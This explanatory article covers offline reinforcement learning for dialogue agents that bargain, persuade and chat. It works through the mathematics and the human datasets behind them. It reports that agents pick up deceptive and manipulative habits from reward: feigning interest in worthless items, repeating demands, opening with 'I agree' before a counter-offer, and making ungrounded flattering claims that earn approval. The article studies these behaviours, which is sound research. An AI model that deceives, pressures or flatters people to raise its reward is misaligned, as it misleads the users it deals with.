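# Offline reinforcement learning for dialogue agents trained on human negotiation, persuasion and sales transcripts

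## How an agent learns from logged conversations

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program on a fixed set of recorded interactions, each scored by its outcome. In dialogue, the recordings are conversations between people, such as a haggle over a used car or an appeal for a charity. The score, or reward, is a number such as the sale price or the size of the donation. The program, called a dialogue agent, learns from these records to choose replies that lead to high rewards, without talking to anyone during training. Researchers adopted the method because practice on live people is slow and expensive. But people who bargain and persuade sometimes push, mislead and flatter, and an agent that learns from their successes may also learn those habits.

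In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) hired crowd workers to play buyer and seller over items from Craigslist, a classified advertising site. One of their conversations serves as an example here. The item is a television about ten years old, listed at $275, and the buyer has a private target of $192. The buyer asks about its condition, and the seller answers that it "works like a champ", with a new lamp and no scratches. The buyer says the price is a little high for such an old set and offers $150. The seller proposes $245, with free delivery if the buyer lives nearby. The buyer offers $225 including delivery, and the seller agrees.

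Supervised fine-tuning can train a language model, a program that gives a probability to every possible next word, to copy this seller. It adjusts the model until the seller's actual replies become likely given the conversation before them. The price plays no part in supervised learning, which, in the words of He and colleagues, "aims to mimic the average human behavior". A filtered version drops the conversations that ended badly and copies the rest, including any poor replies the successful sellers made.

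The program can instead learn which replies came before good prices. It can't learn this from one transcript, because the offer of delivery may have held the price up at $225, or this buyer might have paid $240 without it. With thousands of conversations in which sellers met a low first offer in different ways, the program can start to compare the prices that followed each kind of reply.

### The conversation as a decision process

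The usual formal framework for this comparison is the Markov decision process. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as having states, actions, a transition rule for how one state leads to the next, a reward, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) models the Craigslist task this way, with the agent as seller. The state holds the buyer's latest utterance, the type of move, the current price as a fraction of the list price, and the text of the advertisement. After the buyer's first bid for the television, that fraction is 150/275, or 0.55. The action is the seller's reply: a message, a formal offer, an acceptance or a rejection. The buyer's response then determines the next state. The reward comes only at the end, and equals ten times the sale price divided by the list price, or −20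 if the conversation ends in a rejection. The television's sale earns a reward of 10 × 225/275, or about 8.2.

The seller never sees the buyer's $192, so strictly the process is only partially observed. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) therefore conditions the agent on the whole conversation so far. It also uses smaller actions, each a single token (a word or piece of a word).

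The reward that designers choose before training affects how much risk an agent should take to get a higher price. He et al. gave the seller a utility of 1 at the list price, 0 at the midpoint between the list price and the buyer's target, and −1 for no deal. The midpoint here is $233.50, so a $225 sale scores about −0.20. A seller might be certain of getting $225 but consider holding out for $245. Under the CHAI reward, the extra $20 adds 0.7 points and losing the sale subtracts 28, so holding out raises the expected reward only if the added risk of losing the sale is below about 2.5%. Under the utility of He et al., holding out raises it at any added risk up to about 38%.

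### Return, value and advantage

The return is the sum of the rewards from some point onward, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. The television's reward of 8.2 arrives two seller moves after the seller's $245 proposal, so with γ at 0.95 the return from that proposal is 0.95² × 8.2, or about 7.4. The examples below omit the discount.

A policy is a rule that gives each reply a probability. The behaviour policy describes the people in the transcripts as if they were one speaker, so it need not match any individual. If three in ten sellers respond to a low bid by offering delivery, the behaviour policy gives that reply a probability of 0.3.

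The value of a state, V, is the expected return from that state when the agent follows a given policy. The Q-value is the expected return if the agent gives a particular reply in that state and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage, Q minus V, is how much higher the expected return is with that reply than under the policy alone. The table gives invented figures for the state just after the buyer bids $150.

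| Seller's reply | Share of sellers | Q | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $245 with free delivery | 30% | 7.6 | +0.6 |
| $245, "another buyer is coming tonight" | 10% | 8.4 | +1.4 |
| $245 and nothing more | 40% | 7.2 | +0.2 |
| "$275, take it or leave it" | 20% | 5.0 | −2.0 |

V is 7.0, the average of the Q-values weighted by how often sellers gave each reply. The ultimatum has a low Q-value because some buyers walk away, and the −20 lowers its average. These averages can also mislead. If the sellers who mentioned another buyer tended to have better televisions, and the state does not record that, the Q-value for mentioning another buyer will include the effect of the better televisions.

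In practice no two conversations are the same, so a neural network estimates Q one step at a time. Under the Bellman equation, the value of a reply equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows, Q(s, a) = r + γ·E[V(s′)], where E averages over the buyer's possible responses. Q-learning looks for the best policy instead of the sellers' own, so it replaces V(s′) with the highest Q-value among the replies available in the next state.

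### Practice on people, on simulations and on records

The textbook way to learn Q is online reinforcement learning, in which the agent talks, sees what reward its replies earn, adjusts itself and talks again. He and colleagues trained their bargaining agents for 5,000 dialogues each. If the agents had trained with people, each training run would have required about three-quarters as many paid conversations as the researchers' entire dataset of 6,682 human dialogues, many of them with an agent that could not yet bargain. Levine and colleagues give the example of a shop's sales chatbot, where live trials may cost too much but the shop can record its human sellers at work.

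He He and colleagues had their agents practise with a partner model trained by supervised learning to imitate crowd workers. The agent with the utility reward learned to name a price and refuse to change it. The partner model often gave in after a few turns, but real people got annoyed, and only 22% of their conversations with the agent ended in a deal, compared with 91% of conversations between two humans. The deals the agent closed were at its full target price.

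Large language models have since made simulated partners much more fluent, but not much tougher. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out customer-service tasks with an agent and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. The best of them scored 76.0 out of 100 for similarity to human users, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) points out that an agent trained with a simulator that agrees with its errors can learn to seek the simulator's approval and neglect the task.

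In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant against a language model that played the user. The assistant's reward rose during training, but in a study with 283 participants it beat its untrained version only 50.6% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. An assistant trained against a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58.1% of the time. So simulated practice can work when the simulator has learned from people. Neither of these user studies involved bargaining, where a partner has more reason to be difficult.

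An agent trained only on records has no partner to exploit. But to do better than the sellers in the data, it must sometimes reply differently from them, and the data contains no record of what would have happened next. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, used the term extrapolation error for the resulting problem, in which the agent assigns unrealistic values to actions that are absent from the data.

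The error comes from the maximum in Q-learning. To value the seller's $245 proposal, the algorithm takes the highest Q-value among all possible replies in the next state, where the buyer has said $225. Most of those replies never appear in the transcripts, so the network's estimates for them are guesses, and the maximum selects guesses that are too high. Suppose a thousand unseen replies are each really worth 7.0 and the guesses miss by about one point, independently and as often low as high. The highest guess will be around 10.2, which is more than the reward for a sale at the full list price. The algorithm then uses that number to update the value of the $245 proposal, and the error spreads to earlier replies. An online agent would correct its estimate after trying the overrated reply and getting a poor result, but an offline agent has only the transcripts and can't test the reply.

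Fujimoto and colleagues showed the effect by training two agents on the same stream of experience from a simulated hopping robot. The agent that only learned from the stream did far worse in every trial than the one that produced it by acting. When the data came from an expert, the offline agent soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken. In results that Levine and colleagues reproduce, more data does not generally help, and performance rises at first and then collapses as training goes on. Verma and colleagues expect the problem to be much worse in dialogue, because any string of words is a possible action.

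The remedies keep the agent close to the behaviour policy. Fujimoto and colleagues let it choose only among actions that are likely under a model of the data. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a training term that lowers Q-values in general and raises them for actions in the data, so that the estimated value of a policy tends to be an underestimate. Staying close to what the recorded sellers did protects the agent from producing nonsense, but not from learning unscrupulous tactics that were common and profitable among them.

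Copying has a related weakness, because an agent that copies has no example to follow when a conversation becomes unfamiliar. Levine and colleagues give the known bound for an agent that errs with probability ε per turn in familiar conversations. Its expected number of mistakes over H turns can grow with H²ε, compared with Hε for a learner that can collect corrected examples from its own conversations.

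### Pressure, deception and flattery

Pressure means pushing for agreement through urgency, guilt or persistence after a refusal, without giving a better reason. For example, one agent that He and colleagues trained with a reward for long conversations wrote "i'm sorry. would you accept 36?" after a seller had twice refused $36 for a $60 fitness tracker.

Deception means causing a false belief in the listener. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) gives the example of a seller who knows the features of a house and wants the buyer to come to a showing. The house is small, but the seller says, "The house is quite spacious".

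Flattery is praise or agreement that the agent gives because it raises the reward, whether or not it is true. In an invented example, the agent selling the television writes, "You obviously know your electronics, most people never think to ask about the lamp." The buyer may in fact know electronics, so we can't tell whether this is flattery without knowing whether the agent would have written the same thing to a buyer who did not.

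The categories overlap. "Another buyer is coming tonight" is pressure if it is true, and both pressure and deception if there is no other buyer. An agent can also make ungrounded claims, which have no basis in the facts it was given. Verma and colleagues' agent told a buyer that it had used an iPhone for "Just a month", though the advertisement gave no such figure. The advertisement came from a real Craigslist posting, so the claim may have been true of an actual phone, but the agent had no information to check it against.

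Whether such a claim can be deception depends on a philosophical dispute that Abdulhai and colleagues summarise. Traditionally, to deceive is to cause someone to believe something false. Critics, including Mahon and (in 1988) Carson, find this definition too broad because a seller who mistakenly believes that the television works would count as a deceiver. Linsky, Horne and Faulkner therefore require intent. Others, including Carson in his later work, hold that a person can deceive by causing or maintaining a false belief without believing the claim to be false. Chisholm and Feehan hold that even silence can be deception if it lets someone go on believing something untrue, so a seller who doesn't mention a flickering screen might also be deceiving the buyer.

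English criminal law long took a middle course on intent. The Theft Act 1968 covered deception "whether deliberate or reckless", and recklessness describes the iPhone claim well, if a program can be reckless. Requiring intent is awkward for a language model because there is no agreed way to identify a network's intentions. Without that requirement, though, every factual slip that misleads a listener becomes deception. Abdulhai and colleagues avoid the question by measuring how far the listener's beliefs end up from the facts. Other studies count false statements or ask a judge, and their rates are comparable only if the definitions match.

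### What it means to pick up a tactic

"The agent picked up the tactic from the data" can mean that it uses the tactic about as often as the speakers did, which is the aim of supervised fine-tuning. In the invented table, one seller in ten mentions another buyer, so an agent that copied the sellers faithfully would do so in one conversation in ten.

It can also mean that the agent uses the tactic more often than the speakers did. A common way to turn values into behaviour is to multiply each reply's probability under the behaviour policy by e^(β × advantage), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Snell and colleagues do this token by token. β sets how strongly the values count. With the figures in the table and β at 1, the line about another buyer rises from 10% to about 28%. At β = 3 it reaches 72%, and the ultimatum almost vanishes. The same arithmetic would make the other-buyer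 line rarer if it tended to lose sales, so this kind of training amplifies whatever the reward favours. In experiments by He and colleagues, the reward shifted a harmless habit in this way, though through simulated practice rather than offline training. When the agent rewarded for long conversations played the buyer, 42.4% of its utterances were questions, against 30.2% for their other models. These figures compare agents with each other, not with the human buyers.

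The strongest claim is that the agent uses a tactic that no speaker used. Value learning can produce such a tactic by combining parts of different conversations, which papers call stitching. Suppose one seller in the logs agrees to a low price at once and adds nothing to it. Another bargains hard and then, once the price is settled and the buyer is committed, adds a $30 delivery charge that the buyer pays. Both conversations pass through a similar state, in which the price is settled and the buyer committed. The Bellman equation carries the value of the late charge back through that state to the quick concession, so the agent may learn to win commitment with a low price and add the charge afterwards. Snell and colleagues count this ability as a merit of the method because it lets an agent do better than the best behaviour in its data.

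However, a tactic that is missing from the transcripts may come from the language model's pretraining text rather than from recombination. A reply whose value the agent overestimates can also look like a new strategy. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to count how often the tactic appears in the transcripts and in the outputs of the language model before fine-tuning, a copy fine-tuned without rewards, and the finished agent.

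## What negotiation and persuasion transcripts contain

Research on agents that bargain and persuade often uses four collections of human conversations. People divide up goods in two of them, haggle over a price in another, and ask for a charitable donation in the fourth. The speakers were all workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some of the tactics in the transcripts come from the instructions that researchers gave these workers.

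### How the researchers collected them

For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had pairs of workers split a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each worker saw private point values for the items, which totalled 10 for the whole pool and differed from their partner's. Workers earned $0.15 per dialogue, plus $0.05 for a maximal score, and pairs that failed to agree scored no points. The 5,808 dialogues average 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each.

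He and colleagues wanted richer dialogue, so they took 1,402 real Craigslist advertisements for things like housing, cars, bikes and phones. They made three scenarios from each by setting the buyer's private target at 50%, 70% or 90% of the list price, and collected 6,682 dialogues from these scenarios. Success is measured by the price, though they mention no bonus for getting a better one. They did encourage workers to embellish the item and to bargain over extras such as delivery.

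In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired workers and randomly assigned one to persuade the other to donate part of their pay for the task to Save the Children. The persuader received tips on persuasion strategies, with example sentences, while the other worker knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. After at least ten turns each, both privately entered how much to donate, up to their full pay. Of the 1,017 workers being persuaded, 545 (54%) donated, as did 424 of the persuaders (42%), who were also free to give nothing.

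The size of the gift can be an unreliable measure of success. In a dialogue that Wang and colleagues print, the whole payment is $0.30, but *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) sets the limit at $2.00 when a language model plays the persuader. Wang and colleagues report an average gift of $0.35, while Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, report $2.17 for the same 1,017 dialogues. A few impossible entries may explain the gap. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) gives the range of recorded donations as $0 to $700, and a single $700 entry adds about $0.69 to the average. Training an agent on the raw amounts would give that conversation a far larger reward than a typical one. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by analyzing only whether the person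 gave anything.

In *CaSiNo*, Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) returned to dividing goods. They thought that talk about books and hats was little more than an exchange of offers because the items meant nothing to the players. They therefore had 846 workers play campsite neighbours dividing food, water and firewood, three packages of each, in 1,030 dialogues. Each worker was randomly assigned an order of need for the three items, and a package was worth 5, 4 or 3 points accordingly. Everyone watched a training video that recommended high opening offers, then prepared reasons for their assigned needs. Workers earned $2 plus 8.33 cents a point, so the maximum bonus, for taking every package, was $3. Afterwards they rated the deal and how much they liked their partner, so researchers can use the points or either rating as the reward.

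### Tactics in the appeals for donations

Deal or No Deal has no tactic labels, and He and colleagues give examples of tactics without counting them. Four research assistants labelled each persuader sentence in 300 of the donation dialogues. Of these 4,313 sentences, 1,737 were greetings, proposals and other talk outside the ten strategies. The table gives the seven strategies that are appeals; the other three are kinds of question.

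| Tactic | What the persuader does | Sentences | Share | Link to giving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's record | 779 | 18.1% | −0.11 |
| Donation information | Explains how the gift works | 362 | 8.4% | 0.31 |
| Logical appeal | Argues that the gift will help | 325 | 7.5% | 0.06 |
| Emotional appeal | Arouses empathy, anger or guilt | 237 | 5.5% | 0.03 |
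| Self-modelling | Says "I will donate too" | 150 | 3.5% | −0.02 |
| Foot-in-the-door | Asks for a little first, then more | 134 | 3.1% | 0.06 |
| Personal story | Tells of someone's own giving | 91 | 2.1% | 0.36 |

The last column holds coefficients from a logistic regression on 252 of the people being persuaded. A positive coefficient means that the tactic was associated with a higher chance of donating. Only donation information was statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues point out that people who already meant to donate were more likely to ask how. Personal stories have the largest coefficient, but the tactic appears in only 91 sentences, so the result could easily be noise. Emotional appeals, foot-in-the-door and self-modelling show almost no link to donating. They may work on some people and not on others. Emotional appeals were associated with more donations among extroverts,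 but Wang and colleagues warn against relying on this result.

The label "emotional appeal" covers both touching stories and guilt trips, so it is too broad for identifying pressure. Petrova and colleagues used a finer scheme of 41 strategies and had three language models apply it to all 10,600 persuader turns. Open threats, pressure, urgency and scarcity together made up 0.2% of the turns, or about 21. Guilt was far more common, appearing in 104 dialogues, about one in ten, with lines such as "Don't you want to help stop that?" after a mention of dying children. In those dialogues, 32.7% of people donated, compared with 56.0% in the rest.

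The comparison doesn't show that an agent trained on donations will stop using guilt. It compares whole conversations, while the advantage of a reply depends on what else the speaker could have said at the same moment. If persuaders use guilt mostly after a refusal, those conversations were already going badly, and guilt might be no worse than the alternatives, or even better. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that the cause may run this way. The labels are also unreliable. Only 16 dialogues were labelled as containing guilt by all three models, although the gap was about 23 points under each model's own labels.

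Reciprocity, such as an offer to match the other person's gift, was associated with more donations (72.2% against 52.2%). This seems to conflict with the table, where Wang and colleagues class "I will match your donation" as self-modelling, which had no link to giving. The two schemes define their categories differently, and in both cases the persuader may have made the offer only once the other person was already willing to donate. If the positive link is real, rewarding an agent for donations would favour promises to match them, which the agent has no money to keep.

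### Whether the persuaders kept their word

Human persuaders could keep a promise to donate, and the dataset records what they gave. Wang and colleagues checked promises against donations only for the people being persuaded. Of 236 who agreed during the conversation to donate, 88 gave nothing (37%, though the paper prints 43%) and 22 gave less than they had promised.

No published study seems to have checked whether the persuaders kept their own promises to donate. The totals can't answer this, because they show that 58% of persuaders gave nothing but not how many of these had said they would give. The 150 self-modelling sentences may come from far fewer than 150 people, since one persuader could say it several times, so the figures are compatible with most promises having been honest. The check would be simple, because each dialogue comes with donation records for both speakers (*Counterfactual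 Reasoning Using Predicted Latent Personality Dimensions for Optimizing Persuasion Outcome*, 2024).

### Tactics at the campsite

Chawla and colleagues labelled 4,615 utterances from 396 dialogues, and an utterance could carry more than one label. They left empathy and attempts at coordination out of their analysis because the labellers disagreed too often about them. The table shows how each of the other seven tactics correlates with the points the speaker scored and with how much the partner liked the speaker afterwards.

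| Tactic | Utterances | Share | Own points | Partner's liking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small talk | 1,054 | 22.8% | −0.002 | 0.127 |
| Own need ("I can't take cold") | 964 | 20.9% | 0.022 | −0.086 |
| Appeal to fairness | 439 | 9.5% | −0.084 | −0.180 |
| Someone else's need ("we got kids on this trip") | 409 | 8.9% | −0.045 | −0.113 |
| Asking what the partner wants | 377 | 8.2% | 0.055 | 0.055 |
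| Admitting no need for an item | 196 | 4.2% | −0.066 | 0.089 |
| Belittling the partner's need | 131 | 2.8% | 0.008 | −0.151 |

No tactic was reliably associated with more points for the person who used it. The only significant correlation with a speaker's own points was for appeals to fairness, which went with lower scores, and people may well complain about fairness because they are losing. The partner's opinion of the speaker varied more with the tactic used. People who told a neighbour that they didn't really need the firewood showed no visible difference in score, but their partners liked them less. If these correlations reflect causes, rewarding an agent for points would not discourage this tactic, but rewarding it for the partner's rating would.

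Neither Chawla and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues had a label for flattery, so their labels can't be used to measure how common it was. Wang and colleagues give "You should feel proud of the decision you have made today" as an example of a logical appeal, though it is closer to praise than to logic.

### Lies that speakers marked themselves

None of these labels records whether a speaker was telling the truth, which often only the speaker knows. In 2020, Peskov and colleagues collected this information from players of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make alliances in private and are free to break them. They asked players to mark each of their own messages as honest or not. The instructions, reproduced in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), described a lie as saying what you know to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener.

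*PU-Lie* (2025) counts 17,289 messages from 12 games and classes about 4.5% of them as lies. *UNIDECOR* (2023) counts just over 13,000 messages and gives a rate under 5%, which also includes messages the receiver took for lies. The games are long, so even a rate as low as 4.5% comes to about 65 lies a game, or nine for each player. Fewer of these lies concern moves on the board. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) finds that what it calls deceptive moves account for under 1.7% of all messages.

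Even so, 4.5% probably understates deception. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* observes that some top players deliberately deceive without saying anything untrue, and the players' definition leaves that out. The rate also doesn't apply to bargaining or charity appeals, where speakers have different things to gain from a lie. There is no comparable figure for the four training datasets.

### Invention in role-play

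Workers who play sellers have never owned the items they are selling. If a buyer asks how long they have had an item and the advertisement doesn't include the answer, they make one up, because "I don't know" would spoil the role-play. In one of He and colleagues' test conversations, a buyer asked the age of a fitness tracker and the human seller replied, "I've only had it for about a few months." The part of the advertisement printed in the paper doesn't include an age.

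Some embellishments had a basis in the advertisement. The television seller from the previous section mentioned a new lamp, and the advertisement says that the owner had just installed one. It also says that the set "looks like new", which the seller exaggerated to no scratches. Buyers had even more freedom to invent details because they had no advertisement to contradict. One pleaded for a lower price because the item was for a mother who was very sick, and the buyer had to take leave from work to look after her. The buyer may have had a sick mother, but the purchase was not real.

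Both workers know they are playing a game, so a seller who makes up an answer is hardly lying. The transcript records the answer but not that shared understanding. Supervised fine-tuning treats the made-up answer as the correct reply to the buyer's question, whether or not the facts are in the advertisement. One would expect such training to produce claims like that of Verma and colleagues' agent, which said it had used the iPhone for a month. If confident answers also tended to come before better prices, training on reward would make them even more frequent.

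The camping task mixes true and invented reasons, and nobody can now tell which are which. Workers had to justify a randomly assigned need with reasons "from your personal experiences". One wanted firewood because of arthritis and another wanted food for two teenage boys, details that may be true or invented for the role.

### Claims that are true only of a person

If the two boys are real, the worker who mentioned them was being honest, but the sentence becomes false when an agent copies it, because the agent has no children. The donation dialogues are especially prone to this problem because their speakers were talking about a real charity and their own money. One of the personal stories in them, for example, is about a family that replaced birthday presents with gifts to charity.

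Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, measured how common such lines are. They took about 100 replies from each of nine sources and asked crowd workers whether a machine could truthfully say them. A machine could not truthfully say "that movie made me cry", for example. Raters judged about 10% of the persuaders' lines in the donation dialogues impossible for a machine, compared with about 30% of lines in casual chat between crowd workers and almost none in conversations about booking hotels and restaurants. The 10% estimate is rough because the sample was small and the ratings were noisy. If it is accurate, and if lines are independent, an agent that copied persuaders faithfully would say at least one such thing in about 65% of its conversations, since a persuader speaks about ten times in a dialogue.

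Cleaning the transcripts would not remove the problem entirely, because language models also learn from other human writing. In 2022, Gros and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-3 that it was an AI assistant and gave it human messages that had previously drawn bad replies. Raters still found about 17% of its answers impossible for a machine. Designers now try to address this in the instructions. The 2026 prompt for a machine persuader in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* keeps self-modelling as a strategy, but the agent may only describe its "willingness to help" and may not claim to have done things it hasn't.

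### The first agents built on these data

Lewis et al. and He et al. each trained agents on their own transcripts, then improved the agents with reinforcement learning. Both sets of agents practised against a simulated partner that imitated the workers, so the reinforcement learning was not offline.

Lewis and colleagues ran 4,086 of these practice conversations, regularly training the agent on the human transcripts again so that its English would not drift. Their strongest agent also planned ahead by generating ten candidates for each message, simulating the rest of the conversation five times per candidate, and sending the one with the best average score.

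This agent sometimes asked for items that were worth nothing to it, then gave them up as if making a concession. In the paper's printed example, only the two hats had any value to the agent, at 5 points each. It first asked for everything except the ball, including four worthless books. When the human refused, it said that it needed the hats and the human could have the rest. The human accepted, and the agent scored 10 out of 10 to the human's 6. Lewis and colleagues report many such cases and conclude that their models learned to deceive without anyone designing them to.

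They may be right that the reward produced the tactic. They describe the people in their data as generally honest, and they expected deceptive messages to increase the reward but be unlikely under imitation. However, they don't count how often the humans feigned interest. The planning agent chose among messages proposed by a model trained partly on human talk, so its opening demand can't have been very improbable under that model. Many people also start haggling by asking for nearly everything. The agent never said that it valued the books, so it did not lie by the Diplomacy players' definition. It did deceive in the broader sense if the human came away believing that the books mattered to it.

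Other habits look more like products of the simulated partner. The agents pressured their partners by repeating the same demand turn after turn. This worked better on the simulation than on people, who often preferred no deal and no points to giving in. The agents also opened messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents had picked up a pattern in the transcripts, where a message that begins with agreement usually ends the bargaining, so the simulated partner rarely objected to whatever followed.

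He et al. tried three rewards on the same transcripts: the agent's own utility, the length of the conversation and fairness. The agent rewarded for length asked many questions, as noted above, and also delayed submitting an offer, sometimes after the two sides had already agreed. The fairness reward penalised any difference between the two sides' utilities, and the agent trained on it aimed for a price halfway between the list price and the buyer's target. As a seller, it didn't have access to that target, so it tended to wait for the buyer to name a price first.

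These agents chose between broad moves, such as "propose $150", and then looked up a suitable human sentence to express the move. Reward training could change their strategy but not the sentences available to them, so any claim they made about themselves or the goods came from a worker. One agent of this design, which had no reward training, played a buyer and told a human seller that it really needed a fitness tracker. When He and colleagues applied the rewards to agents that wrote their own sentences word by word, the agents' language became repetitive. Three sentences made up 81.6% of what the utility agent said, and everything that the fairness and length agents said. The researchers did not count false claims about the goods for any of these agents, so the effect of the three rewards on honesty is unmeasured.

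## Rewarding signs that the user is pleased (2019 to 2025)

A bargaining agent can take its reward from the sale price, but casual conversation has no sale price. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) took the reward from the user's replies instead. If the user laughed or wrote something warm, the bot's previous message counted as a good one. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with more data and different rewards. Levine and colleagues list earlier dialogue systems that used offline learning for booking flights and finding restaurants, but the bots in these two papers had to hold open-ended conversations and choose each word from a vocabulary of 20,000.

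### Scoring the logs

The recorded conversations were between people and bots, not between two people. The team trained more than 40 dialogue models on film dialogue and casual Reddit conversations, then put them on a website where people could chat with them. The behaviour policy was therefore a mixture of chatbots. The 2019 bots learned from 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply, and the 2020 study collected 46,061 pairs. In 2019, most of the reward came from users' reactions.

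The team scored the feeling in a user's reply with a program that predicts which of 64 emojis would go with a text. They gave happy emojis positive weights and unhappy ones negative weights. They measured laughter by counting "ha", and later also "lol". The 2019 reward combined these two scores with five others: the number of words the user wrote, the number of turns, whether the user's mood improved, whether the bot's message was close in meaning to the user's, and whether the bot asked a question. Each of the seven scores had a weight between 0.12 and 0.16.

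In 2020 the team computed 30 possible rewards, checked them against the up and down votes that users could give each message, and kept eight that matched the votes. They left out the number of turns because upvoted messages did not come from longer conversations. Only two of the eight, positive feeling and laughter in the user's reply, measured the user's reaction, and together they carried a fifth of the weight. Half the weight was on the bot's own behaviour, including the positive feeling in its message, so a bot could now earn part of its reward by being cheerful, however the user responded.

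### The penalty for drifting from the pretrained model

Each new bot started as a copy of a language model pretrained on the Reddit conversations. Training then estimated a Q-value for every possible next word. At the end of a bot's message, training added the user's recorded reply to the conversation and calculated the value of the new state from the bot's estimates for the first word of its next message. The discount γ was only 0.5, so the bots learned mainly from immediate reactions.

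The team used two methods to stop the bots from overvaluing words that the logs didn't cover. One was to use pessimistic estimates of future value. The network computed each estimate five times, with different parts switched off at random, and training used the lowest result. Where the logs contain little evidence, the five results tend to vary widely, so the lowest is well below the average.

The other method was a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model, called KL-control. It trains the bot to maximise

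L(q) = E_q[r(τ)]/c − D_KL[q(τ) ‖ p(τ)]

Here τ is a sequence of words, q(τ) is its probability under the bot in training, and p(τ) is its probability under the pretrained model. The reward r(τ) is divided by c, which the team set to 2. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log q(τ) − log p(τ) over the sequences the bot produces. It is zero when the bot's probabilities match the pretrained model's and grows as they differ more. For a single word a in conversation s, the objective becomes r/c + log p(a|s) − log π(a|s), where π is the bot's policy. The middle term penalises words that are improbable under the pretrained model, and the last term penalises the bot for putting all its probability on one word.

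For a single choice, the policy that maximises this objective multiplies each word's pretrained probability by e^(Q/c) and rescales. This is the rule from the first section with β equal to 1/c, or 0.5, except that it starts from the pretrained model instead of the behaviour policy. Suppose the pretrained model gives a sensible next word a probability of one in ten and a nonsensical one a probability of one in a million. Ordinary Q-learning picks the nonsensical word if its estimated reward is even slightly higher. With the penalty, that estimate has to be about 23 points higher (2 × ln(100,000)) before the two words are equally likely.

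The penalty also limits how far errors spread to earlier words. A version called Ψ-learning replaces the maximum over the next words with a soft maximum, log Σ exp(Ψ), where Ψ is the Q-value with the penalty included. Because every Ψ contains log p, the soft maximum weights each estimate by the word's pretrained probability. In the first section's example of a thousand unseen replies, each actually worth 7.0, the highest guess was about 10.2. If c is 2 and the pretrained model gives all thousand replies equal probability, the soft maximum is only about 7.25.

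The penalty restrains fluent replies much less. If a cheerful reply and a neutral one are equally probable under the pretrained model, a two-point advantage in estimated reward makes the cheerful one 2.7 times as likely, whether or not it is true.

### How people rated the bots

In 2019, 90 crowd workers chatted with the trained bots and gave 718 ratings, and in 2020, 80 workers gave 600. They rated quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy on seven-point scales, so a bot's total could range from 5 to 35.

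The penalty clearly helped. In 2020 the bot trained by Q-learning without it scored 8.70, and one that used Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, adapted to words, scored 10.17. The bots with the penalty scored 12.18 using the ordinary maximum and 11.30 using the soft one. But the pretrained model, which had no reward training, scored highest, at 16.03.

Users showed more signs of pleasure with the soft-maximum bot than with the pretrained model (0.25 against −0.04 on a standardised measure of positive reactions), but they rated its conversation worse. Jaques and colleagues think repetition was a large part of the reason. The rating for diversity fell from 4.05 to 2.30, and they suspect that the bots had narrowed their conversation to a few topics that had earned high rewards in a small dataset. The low ratings therefore aren't evidence that users found the bot's cheerfulness insincere.

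The team also trained bots on one reward at a time, each with the penalty and the soft maximum. The table gives their total ratings. The two studies used different pretrained models, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

| Reward used alone | 2019 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive feeling in the user's reply | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| User's laughter | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| User's up and down votes | 13.00 | 14.53 |
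| Bot asks questions | 14.71 | 14.05 |
| Bot's message close in meaning to the user's | 12.43 | 12.85 |
| Bot uses the same words as the user | not tried | 14.60 |
| Number of words the user writes | 13.70 | not tried |
| Number of turns | 13.57 | not tried |
| User's mood improves | 13.60 | not tried |
| Positive feeling in the bot's own message | not tried | 12.05 |
| Bot avoids repeating itself | not tried | 15.48 |
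| No reward training | 18.59 | 16.03 |

No reward raised the total above that of the pretrained model. The 95% confidence intervals extend roughly two points either side, so most of the differences between rewards could be due to chance. The votes were the most direct sign of approval, but users cast too few to train on well.

### What the bots wrote to earn the reward

Without the penalty, the 2019 bot asked a question in every message and used the maximum of 30 tokens each time, producing lines like "where did you say to me?". The reward for asking questions was easy to earn because half of it came from including a question word and half from including a question mark.

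With the penalty, the bots wrote plausible, cheerful English. When a user opened with "hey, what's up?", the 2019 bot said it was glad to see them and added "i'm so happy that you're not alone". The user called this very nice. In 2020 a bot answered the same greeting with "i hope you have a great day and i wish you the best", and the user found it very sweet. The greeting doesn't indicate whether the user is alone, so the 2019 bot's claim was ungrounded, but it drew the kind of thanks that the emoji program would score as positive.

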